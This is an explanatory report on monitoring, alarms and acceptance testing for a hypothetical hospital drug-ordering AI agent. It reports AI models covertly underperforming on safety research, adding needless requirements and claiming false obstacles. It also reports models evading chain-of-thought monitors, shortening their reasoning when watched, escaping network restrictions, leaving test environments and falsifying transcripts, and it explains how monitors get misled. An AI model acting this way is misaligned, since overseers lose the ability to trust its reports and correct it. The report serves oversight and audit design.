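For the ordering agent, *r* is 1 in 50,000. In the table, we assume that the monitor catches 90% of harmful steps and that a pharmacist needs three minutes to deal with each alarm.

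| False-alarm rate per step | False alarms a day | Alarms that are real | Pharmacists' time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | About 1 in 560 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 50 | About 1 in 57 | 2.5 hours |
| 0.01% | 5 | About 15 in 100 | 18 minutes |
| 0.001% | 0.5 | About 64 in 100 | 4 minutes |

A 1% rate is realistic, since Google DeepMind's selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests. At 1%, three pharmacists would have to work full time on the alarms to find slightly less than one fault a day, and they would probably stop trying. *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms had proved true. Pharmacists who did the same would ignore nearly all of the 501 alarms, probably including the real one.

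A false-alarm rate of 0.01% makes the workload easy to manage but is hard to prove. The hospital would need about 30,000 harmless steps without an alarm. The agent takes that many steps in under 15 hours, but someone has to confirm that they were harmless, and one person reading 80 steps a day would need 375 days.

An easier way to reach a low false-alarm rate is to have a second monitor recheck the first one's alarms. If the second also has a 1% false-alarm rate, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, only 5 of the 500 false alarms remain. If it wrongly flags half of the steps that the first wrongly flagged, 250 remain. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) describes research on combining several monitors within a cost limit, and a method that detects harmful changes in a system's inputs while guaranteeing a limit on false alarms. The guarantee helps only if that limit is low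 enough for faults as rare as the agent's.

The hospital can also monitor fewer things. The unit clause holds a task only when the database omits a unit, which happens about 20 times a day. If half of the agent's harmful steps came from missing units, one hold in 40 would stop a harmful step. The rule would miss the other half, but its alarms would be correct about 14 times as often as those of a monitor that checks everything with a 1% false-alarm rate.

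### Experiments in which people did better

The strongest evidence for showing people more comes from research on military robots. In *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (2014), Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory divided the information an agent can display into three levels. Applied to Ward 7's blood thinner, they might look like this:

| Level | What it covers | Display for Ward 7 |
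|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state and plan | "Stock 40. No order planned." |
| 2 | Reasoning | "40 boxes of ten is 400 vials. The reorder level is 100." |
| 3 | Expected outcome and uncertainty | "Enough for 31 days if 40 means boxes. The database gave no unit." |

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, where participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent proposed a preferred plan and a second choice, and the participant picked one. People made better choices when the display showed more levels, and neither their workload nor their response time increased.

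Other experiments broadly support this. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024) reviewed 17 experiments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* and found an overall trend in favour of transparency. The results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well the display combined the extra information with the operator's main work. They concluded that transparency looked promising for people who respond to an agent's proposals or supervise agents, without adding to their mental workload. They did not extend that conclusion to people who only monitor them.

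That distinction matters for the hospital because the agent normally acts without anyone's approval. When the software holds a task until a pharmacist confirms the unit, the situation is similar to Mercado's experiment, and a level 3 display is likely to help. This research gives much less support for a screen that scrolls through a new step every 1.7 seconds.

Extra detail can also undo the benefit of disclosure. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised a convoy while an agent recommended route changes. When they knew little about their surroundings, seeing the agent's reasoning made them less likely to accept its advice uncritically. Adding ambiguous information to the display made them more complacent again, and they performed worse.

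### Experiments in which people did worse

Showing people how a model works can make them worse at noticing its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple pricing model. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its estimates. People who saw a short formula could predict the model's output better, but they didn't follow its advice more closely. People who saw the formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large errors, apparently because they had too much information to process.

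Explanations can also make people too willing to accept an AI system's advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether reviews were positive and answer questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

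*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference, but this average covers many kinds of explanation, so some kinds may still help. Many of the participants were online volunteers with little at stake. A professional such as a pharmacist might take more care, but would also have other work to do.

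In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg asked people which earlier step in a language model's written reasoning had influenced a later one. The researchers had found the answers by testing how changing each step affected the rest. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Someone who reads the ordering agent's reasoning may therefore form a clear but wrong account of the decision, even if the text is faithful.

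*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) also found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. More encouragingly, people relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) offers a way to reconcile these findings by arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person check the advice. "The database gave no unit" allows such a check because the pharmacist can have someone look at the shelf. "About a month's supply" only repeats the conclusion in a more reassuring form. This would explain why the level 3 display helps and a fluent paragraph often doesn't, though nobody has tested the idea on an agent like the hospital's.

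#### Alarm floods

Alarms in industrial plants are a form of disclosure, and operators can receive too many of them. On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. The Health and Safety Executive, the UK's workplace safety regulator, found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. The fault had been developing for hours, and the number of alarms made it harder to see what was wrong.

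EEMUA, an association of companies that run industrial plants, publishes a widely used guide called *Alarm Systems*. It treats an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as likely to be manageable for one operator. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the ordering agent's monitor would raise more than three times as many.

Hospitals have the same trouble with bedside monitors. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, counted more than 2.5 million alarms from 461 intensive-care patients in 31 days. They checked about 12,700 of the alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false. New alerts about stock would reach staff who have already learned to discount alarms.

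### When more text makes an AI monitor worse

AISI's tests suggest that an AI monitor can miss more violations when it has more to read. In a simulated security exercise, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the agent's full reasoning.

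OpenAI's system card reports this result without explaining it or giving the number of records. If both conditions used the same number, the smallest that fits the rounded percentages is 37. If the conditions were independent samples of that size, the true difference could be anywhere from about 12 to 53 percentage points. The result is decent evidence that the reasoning made this monitor worse in this exercise, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

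Other research suggests that more disclosure does help monitors. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argued that monitors could catch more misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning than by watching its actions alone. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested this with 13 evaluations covering 24 simulated environments. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Letting a monitor think longer also helped more when it could read the model's reasoning. Results were weaker on some tests, including one of whether monitors could detect that a model was trying to please the user.

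OpenAI scored the monitors by multiplying the share of relevant cases they caught by the share of other cases they correctly left alone. A monitor can score well on this measure and still raise too many false alarms to be useful for finding rare faults. One that got 90% of each kind of case right would score 0.81, but it would raise about 5,000 false alarms a day on the ordering agent's 50,000 daily steps.

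#### What separates the cases

Part of the difference is probably that the monitors had to detect different things. Some of OpenAI's tests measure whether the monitor can tell that a hint changed the model's answer. An answer of "C" looks the same with or without a hint, so a monitor that can't read the reasoning has little evidence to use. In AISI's exercise, the actions alone revealed four in five violations. Reading the reasoning could therefore add less, and there were more correct judgements it could lead the monitor to abandon.

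The missed order on Ward 7 shows how this could happen. The lack of an order would look wrong to a monitor that saw only the agent's actions, because the database returned 40 and the reorder level was 100. It would look sensible to a monitor that also saw the agent's reasoning, which said the ward had 400 vials. If the agent had written "The unit is missing, so I'll guess boxes", the same access would have exposed the mistake.

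The benefit of disclosure therefore depends on whether the text admits a problem or justifies it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) warns that rationalisation or biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the model is not trying to. The risk is greatest when the monitor has no other evidence. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

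OpenAI's 2025 tests also used older models, such as o4-mini and GPT-5 Thinking, whereas AISI's exercise used GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says that Astra-class models could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instruct the model to do so. It has seen no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary text. According to Infobae, OpenAI also found that Astra shortened its reasoning in one test when told that someone was monitoring it. Zvi quotes the company as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading monitoring in some tests, though he accepts that monitors with access to both the model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular sabotage attempts.

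AISI also points to the risk that models from the same family may share blind spots. Both models in the exercise came from OpenAI. But shared blind spots can't fully explain the missed violations, because the same monitor missed far fewer when it saw only the actions. At most, the models' similarity might explain why the monitor found the other model's reasoning convincing.

Researchers could separate these explanations by rerunning the same records with one change at a time. If a monitor from another developer still detected violations well when given the full reasoning, shared blind spots would be the likely cause. If neutral text of the same length reduced detection as much as the reasoning did, the problem would be that the violation was lost among too many harmless words. If only text that defended the action reduced detection, the problem would be that the argument misled the monitor.

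An operator can reduce the risk that an AI's reasoning will lead a monitor to dismiss a violation by running two monitors separately. One checks only the AI's actions, the other checks both its actions and its reasoning, and the software raises an alarm if either flags a violation. Based on AISI's figures, this setup would miss at most 19% of violations, because the reasoning could no longer cancel an alarm raised by the actions alone. If the two monitors' misses were unrelated, it would miss about 10%. However, the false alarm rate would rise, possibly to as much as the sum of the two monitors' rates.

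Developers could also report how well monitors do with actions only, with reasoning only and with everything, for each type of threat, including a case of biased reasoning, as Davies and Bearman recommend. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish some comparisons of this kind, but with different tasks and measures, so the companies are hard to compare. The breakdown by threat is essential because an average can hide a dangerous case. If reasoning raised detection by 10 points in nine scenarios and lowered it by 32 in the tenth, the average would still be a gain of almost 6 points.

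#### Faults that neither text nor actions reveal

A monitor with full access can still miss a problem. OpenAI's researchers noticed that, when working on safety research, GPT-6 Astra was adding needless requirements, abandoning working solutions and reporting false obstacles. In most of these sessions the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the company's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment, according to passages quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

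Astra completed about 16% of the hidden requirements when a coding task was presented as work on AI capabilities, and about 10% when a matched task was presented as safety research. The researchers measured this gap by comparing results across many tasks, and it would not be visible in any single record. OpenAI's Marcus Williams says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggests that the model may have found the tasks dubious but not wanted to refuse openly.

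The hospital could similarly compare shortages across wards each month. If the agent ordered too little for one ward, this comparison would reveal the pattern, even though each task might look reasonable on its own. The comparison requires a few numbers about each task and very little of its text.

### Recording everything and showing little

Engineers usually deal with overload by keeping the full record but showing people only what they need to act on. Pilots call one version of this the quiet or dark cockpit. On an Airbus airliner, most lights on the overhead panel stay off while everything is normal, so a lit one stands out. The warning system also holds back less urgent alerts during the busiest part of take-off, when reading them could be more dangerous than the faults.

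A layered display for the ordering agent could work the same way. The reading times below are again based on a speed of 20,000 tokens an hour.

| Layer | Who sees it | Contents | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Duty pharmacist, at once | The ward, the problem, what to check and the deadline | 10 seconds |
| Evidence | Pharmacist who opens the alarm | The database's reply, the agent's conclusion and the reorder level | 1 minute |
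| Relevant steps | Engineer | The six steps that led to the missed order | 36 minutes |
| Whole task | Investigator, after an incident | All 50 steps | 5 hours |

The unit and probe clauses would produce about 40 alarms a day, or one every 36 minutes. That is well within EEMUA's guideline, provided the pharmacist isn't also watching several other systems.

Some people who otherwise want more transparency support the idea. *Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026), a Google-funded guide for managers, defines transparency by its usefulness. It compares transparency to a building's documentation, where occupants need exit signs, operators need blueprints and inspectors need compliance reports. In the guide's survey of 400 people, end users most wanted sources, privacy information and signs of how confident the system was, while developers and policymakers put more weight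 on training data and independent audits.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also advises developers who build on these two open models to filter, moderate or summarise the raw reasoning before ordinary users see it. OpenAI did not train the reasoning to look acceptable, so it can contain invented facts and language that breaks the company's own rules. Under this approach, investigators would still get the original reasoning.

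Layered disclosure can also produce new information on demand. OpenAI found that monitors did better when they could ask a model a follow-up question about a finished task, such as whether it had done "something sketchy", and read its reasoning about the question. Reading only the model's reply helped less. The operator needs to generate this extra text only when something needs a closer look. At the hospital, an alarm about a stock figure could automatically trigger the question "What did you assume about the unit?"

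#### What a quiet display gives up

Most people will never look below the top layer. Only 32% of the end users in Smith and Luka's survey had ever opened a model card, one of the most common transparency documents. A supplier that discloses a serious weakness only in the third layer has, in practice, told almost nobody. So the choice of what triggers an alarm matters more than how complete the record beneath it is.

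That choice can go badly wrong. Boeing designed its 737 MAX to alert pilots when the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display. The US House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing found the error in 2017, judged that it didn't affect safety and postponed the repair. Boeing had also left an automatic flight-control system out of the pilots' manual. In 2018 and 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor activated that system on two aircraft, and both crashed, killing 346 people. Neither aircraft had a working alert. It is unclear whether one would have prevented the crashes, but the pilots had less information than the designers originally thought they needed.

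The hospital's display has the same weakness. Before anyone knew that missing units were a problem, no rule would have raised an alarm about them, so the pharmacist's screen would have stayed dark while Ward 7 used up its last vials. With luck, a nurse who had just seen a nearly empty shelf might have noticed "400 vials" on a busier screen.

People who see only alarms may also lose the knowledge they need to respond to them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automation leaves operators with the hardest problems while taking away the routine practice that prepares them. A pharmacist who hasn't placed an order by hand for a year will be slower to do so when the agent stops.

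A correct alarm doesn't help if nobody acts on it in time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that monitoring offers limited protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to step in. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on its internet access during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. The ordering agent would take about 5,200 steps in that time. A rule that paused the run automatically could have shortened the delay, but more disclosure would not have.

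Supporters of non-interruptible transparency could object that a filter is just another way to turn disclosure off. The Humanity Framework's charter forbids anyone to rate-limit disclosure, and an operator who controls the alarm rules can keep almost anything from the people on duty. This objection is strong if the operator can change those rules secretly, but much weaker if every signal is still recorded, each rule change is logged with the name of the person who made it, and an auditor can see the complete list of signals left off the display.

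The hospital can also check what its filter hides by showing a pharmacist the evidence for five tasks each day, chosen at random from those that raised no alarm. This takes five minutes. It would find the agent's harmful steps only about once in 200 days, so it can't replace the alarms. But if the filter were hiding a problem that affected 5% of tasks, the pharmacist would have an 83% chance of seeing at least one example within a week. The checks would also keep the pharmacist familiar with the agent's ordinary work.

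## Checking a system that claims to comply

Suppose the supplier says the ordering agent meets the contract, and offers the log, the probe scores and the alarm counts as proof. All of this comes from the system under test, so the hospital also needs evidence from elsewhere. A four-part acceptance test can provide it. The order of the parts matters because the tester needs to know the log is trustworthy before using it to score the rest.

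### Completeness

The tester begins by comparing the log with records that other people keep.

| Independent record | What it should match | What a mismatch can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler's list of orders | Orders in the log | Orders that went around the gateway, or entries that someone removed |
| Stock database's own query log | About 2,000 stock readings a day | Unrecorded readings, including those in tasks that ended without an order |
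| Supplier's bill for tokens | About 100 million generated tokens a day | Text the model wrote off the record |
| Traffic records from the hospital's network | Connections between the agent and the gateway | Connections to any other address |

An order that reached the wholesaler without a log entry is much more worrying than a logged order that never reached it, which is usually caused by a crash. The wholesaler's list doesn't cover cases like Ward 7, where the agent placed no order, so the tester also needs the database's query log.

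If the supplier bills for 100 million tokens and the log contains only 97 million, the missing 3 million amount to 1,500 steps. There may be an innocent reason, such as replies that the model had to regenerate after the network lost them, but the supplier should have to document it.

Totals can match even if the text is false. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR found agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All the changes it found were small, but METR couldn't rule out having missed better forgeries. A hash chain can't catch false text, but the supplier's servers could send a fingerprint of each reply straight to the auditor, who would compare it with the logged version.

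### The blackout drill

Next, the tester cuts the disclosure channel without warning, most simply by unplugging the logging server, and times the system's response. The tester should also fill the recorder's disk, disconnect the watchdog, and make the feed repeat old data, since a frozen dashboard can look normal.

The tester then compares the times with the deadlines in the record clause. In a drill at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, the software might block orders after 33 seconds, within its 35-second limit, while the engineer takes 41 minutes instead of 15 because the alert went to a colleague on leave. The hospital would then have failed the drill even though the agent passed. A second recorder, which the agent can't reach, should run throughout the drill to show whether the agent behaved differently once the main log was down.

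The tester can repeat the software part hundreds of times a night on a test copy, but testing the staff takes much longer. Showing with 95% confidence that they miss the deadline less than 5% of the time requires 59 drills without a failure, or almost five years at one drill a month.

The drill must also cover every kind of work the agent does, including maintenance and trial runs. Henry stresses that chain-of-thought monitoring wasn't running during the Hugging Face incident. A drill on OpenAI's monitored coding traffic would not have exposed that gap.

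### Planted faults

The tester now introduces known errors, such as a reply with no unit or an outdated pack size, and counts how many the system discloses to the right person before the deadline. A late alarm counts as a miss. The tester should also include harmless cases, because otherwise a system that raised an alarm every time would get full marks.

The 3/*n* limit on tests of the unit clause also applies here. A system that misses a share *p* of faults has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of catching all *n* independent faults in a test. Setting that chance to 5% gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. To show a miss rate below 0.1%, a tester therefore needs to plant about 3,000 faults and see the system catch them all. Running 3,000 full tasks on a test copy at the agent's usual speed takes three days.

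A test that allows no misses is hard on good systems. One with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would still fail it 78% of the time. The tester can make the test fairer by planting more faults and allowing a few misses:

| Misses allowed | Faults needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
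| 0 | About 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | About 4,700 | 31% | 92% |
| 5 | About 10,500 | 57% | 99.9% |

The contract must fix the number of allowed misses beforehand. Otherwise the supplier could keep adding faults until the result looked good.

The faults must also be independent. Suppose the tester writes 100 scenarios and makes 30 versions of each by changing the drug and the ward. If the system's results on versions of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 versions count as only about 194 independent faults (3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.5)). The upper bound then rises from 0.1% to 1.5%.

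Few signals based on a model's internals could meet a 0.1% limit anyway. Under the sample probe clause, the probe has to catch only 80% of misreadings. It would have to catch at least 87 of 100 planted misreadings to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence.

#### Why real faults may be harder to catch

People who plant faults tend to choose ones they can already describe, which a detector's developers probably had in mind too. Each planted fault is usually a single error, whereas the misreading on Ward 7 may have required both a missing unit and a clerk's misleading note. Staff also pay closer attention when they know a test is under way.

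The model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that special training cut "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, from 13% to 0.4% in tests of its o3 model. OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise evaluations could have affected the results.

Real faults would be better evidence, but at about one a day, collecting 3,000 would take more than eight years. The hospital can still compare a small number of real faults with the planted ones. Suppose the system catches 97 of 100 planted faults but 14 of 20 real errors that nurses find by counting random shelves. Its true rate for real errors of that kind could be from 46% to 88%, which is imprecise but clearly worse than 97%. The hospital should use the lower figure when deciding how many shelves to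 count.

### The reader test

A system can pass the first three parts and still show people information they can't use. For the last part, the tester shows duty pharmacists real alarm screens, gives them a realistic amount of time, and records what they do. Some of the alarms should be false, because otherwise a pharmacist who holds every task would get a perfect score. A comparison group sees only the database's reply, and if that group does just as well, the agent's explanation isn't helping.

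The test should include fluent explanations that the tester knows are wrong, such as ones that failed a counterfactual test, to find out whether they lead pharmacists to abandon a correct decision. If the screen shows a confidence figure, the tester can check its calibration on the same cases.

Even if 20 pharmacists all handle a case correctly, up to 14% of pharmacists in general might get it wrong. Giving each pharmacist ten cases doesn't produce 200 independent results, since someone who misunderstands "pack size" once will probably do so again. To show an error rate below 5%, the tester needs 59 pharmacists and no errors, so the hospital may have to recruit some of them from other hospitals.

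The other recipients need their own tests. The tester can plant a fault and check whether the developer can reproduce it from the file the hospital sends. The tester can also switch off an alarm rule without telling the auditor, then check whether the auditor can find it.

### Repeating the test

A pass applies only to the version tested, because an update can change both the model's errors and how well the system discloses them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* puts the average time between major model releases at about 110 days and rates assurance about the model itself as the quickest to go out of date. If the test is annual, the hospital could end up relying on results from three versions ago.

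The parts of the check can run on different schedules. The completeness comparison can run every night, since software does the matching. The planted-fault test should run after every model update, and the reader test after every change to the screen. Drills should continue even when the software hasn't changed, because rotas and phone numbers still do, and they should come at times staff can't predict.

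Repairs to a monitoring system also need testing. The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* that a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They found a weakness that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

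### Who does the checking

A supplier that designs and marks its own test can tune the system to pass. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes assessments that confirm how a developer ran its own tests from those that use independent methods. Reading the supplier's test report provides only confirmation, so an independent check needs a separate test, such as unplugging the logging server. Whoever runs the test should report exactly what they tested. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says such reports increasingly need to disclose the system, its access to tools and the software around it.

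#### Internal audit

Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board, and in principle they have unrestricted access. They are therefore well placed to run surprise drills and nightly comparisons. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* notes that ordinary IT auditors have most of the skills needed to check logging and monitoring, while testing the model itself requires scarce specialists. The paper also describes ways to protect secrets, such as a secure room or access that expires. But internal auditors depend on the company for their jobs, and the company need not publish their reports.

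#### Outside auditors in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, becoming the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The annual audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to work on its premises. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

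The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, including the developer's own published safety framework. The framework must address the risk of a model getting around oversight, so an audit could cover monitoring, but the law does not require a blackout drill or planted faults. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version.

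Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. The Illinois law has the same revenue and computing thresholds as California's SB 53, so it probably won't cover the ordering agent's model either. The hospital would have to require an audit in its contract.

#### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, makes the case for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The paper says that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

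Anthropic and OpenAI have both started bringing in outside researchers, on quite different terms. The comparison below draws on UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
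| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Systems | Internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Code, data, training records and model versions relevant to agreed claims |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Publication | Anthropic can't block a report, but can remove narrow categories such as customer data | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence it includes |
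| Right to explain limits | METR can describe what Anthropic removed and whether it agrees | Apollo can describe the conditions and limits of its work |

Anthropic has begun to keep its pledge with one evaluator. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on 15 October and said the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also involved. Accenture's independence is open to question because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter from evaluators who oppose such commercial ties. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up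 with the documents.

OpenAI has only partly kept its promise. On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

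Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's commitment. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported that limits on Apollo's access could leave it unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo's right to explain those limits is therefore valuable, because readers might otherwise assume that an evaluation that found no problems had checked everything.

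### What should follow a failed test

People agree that the supplier should try to fix the fault, but they disagree about what the system may do in the meantime and whether anyone should use a system that can't be made readable at all.

Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue in the legal publication *Lawfare* (November 2026) that advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability", and that AI which people can't monitor undermines accountability. A regulator who made scrutability a condition of use would keep a system that failed the check out of service until it passed. Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, adds that a developer that can't read its model has nothing to disclose. A rule that punished only concealment would therefore leave developers with an incentive to build models they can't read. Galetti's suggestion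 that OpenAI designed Astra with this incentive in mind is speculation, and OpenAI says it didn't intend Astra to write out less of its reasoning, but the incentive exists whatever OpenAI intended.

Others who value readable reasoning ask for less. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers prefer designs that need written reasoning, "all else equal", until other methods give similar insight. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends that they consider how their design decisions affect monitoring. Under either recommendation, a developer could decide that a large gain in capability was worth losing readable reasoning.

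A comparative rule would be more practical than an absolute standard, because nobody can fully interpret any current large language model. The supplier could release a new version only if that version disclosed at least as many planted faults as the old one, no matter how much better it was at ordering medicines.

#### Limits on what the system may do

One alternative is to restrict the system's actions and worry less about its reasoning. The hospital could cap the size of orders, allow only approved wholesalers, and require a pharmacist to close any task involving a critical drug. These limits work whether or not anyone understands the model. Similarly, *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) points out that institutions have long used monitoring, audit and quality control to manage processes that no one person can follow.

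But limits also need checking. OpenAI needed records to discover that its agents had left the test environment they were supposed to stay inside. Limits cover only the actions somebody thought to restrict. A cap on order size would not have helped Ward 7, although the rule about critical drugs probably would have. Schliesser also expects language models to replace some of the steps people can follow in the administrative processes that exist to manage opacity. If the hospital's auditors used a similar model to review the agent, they would have two opaque systems to check.

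#### Liability for outcomes

Some people would let developers build what they like but make them pay for any harm that results. Developers know their systems best, so they could choose the cheapest effective precaution, which may not be transparency. California is already testing a version of this approach in court. ITPro reports that the state has sued OpenAI, and that California's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

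But a claimant usually has to prove what caused the harm. Without a log, a patient who missed doses of a blood thinner would struggle to show that the agent had misread a stock figure, so an unreadable system could be cheaper to defend than a readable one. A court could remove that advantage by presuming fault when the operator can't produce a log. The new state laws don't help the patient much either. According to Wilson Sonsini, neither the Illinois act nor New York's lets private individuals sue under it. Damages also come after the harm, and for a large enough disaster they could exceed what the developer can pay.

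#### Proof by performance

Evaluators can also judge the system purely by its results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers explained how it relieves pain. If the agent completed 30,000 varied tasks without harm, the 3/*n* bound would put its rate of harmful tasks below 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the assumed current rate. The tasks would take the agent 30 days, and confirming that every result was right would take considerable labour. A hospital choosing between two agents might find this evidence more useful than a readable explanation.

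Unlike aspirin, however, the agent changes every 110 days and may be able to tell when it is being tested. Testing is also impractical for rare disasters. Showing that fewer than 1 task in 10 million causes one would take 30 million tasks, or 82 years at the agent's pace. A developer who wants to make such a claim sooner needs evidence about how the system works, or limits strong enough to make the disaster impossible.

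The hospital's response can depend on which part of the test the ordering agent failed. If the log is incomplete, the agent should stop acting alone, because all the other results are in doubt. If it failed on planted faults, it could continue with a pharmacist approving every decision on critical drugs, including decisions not to order. If the screen is confusing, the screen should be redesigned. None of these failures requires the hospital to ban every model it can't read, since wards can usually detect a shortage and correct it. The case for a ban is much stronger when an agent could do rare and irreversible harm, because a good record is weak evidence that the agent is safe and compensation can't undo the harm.
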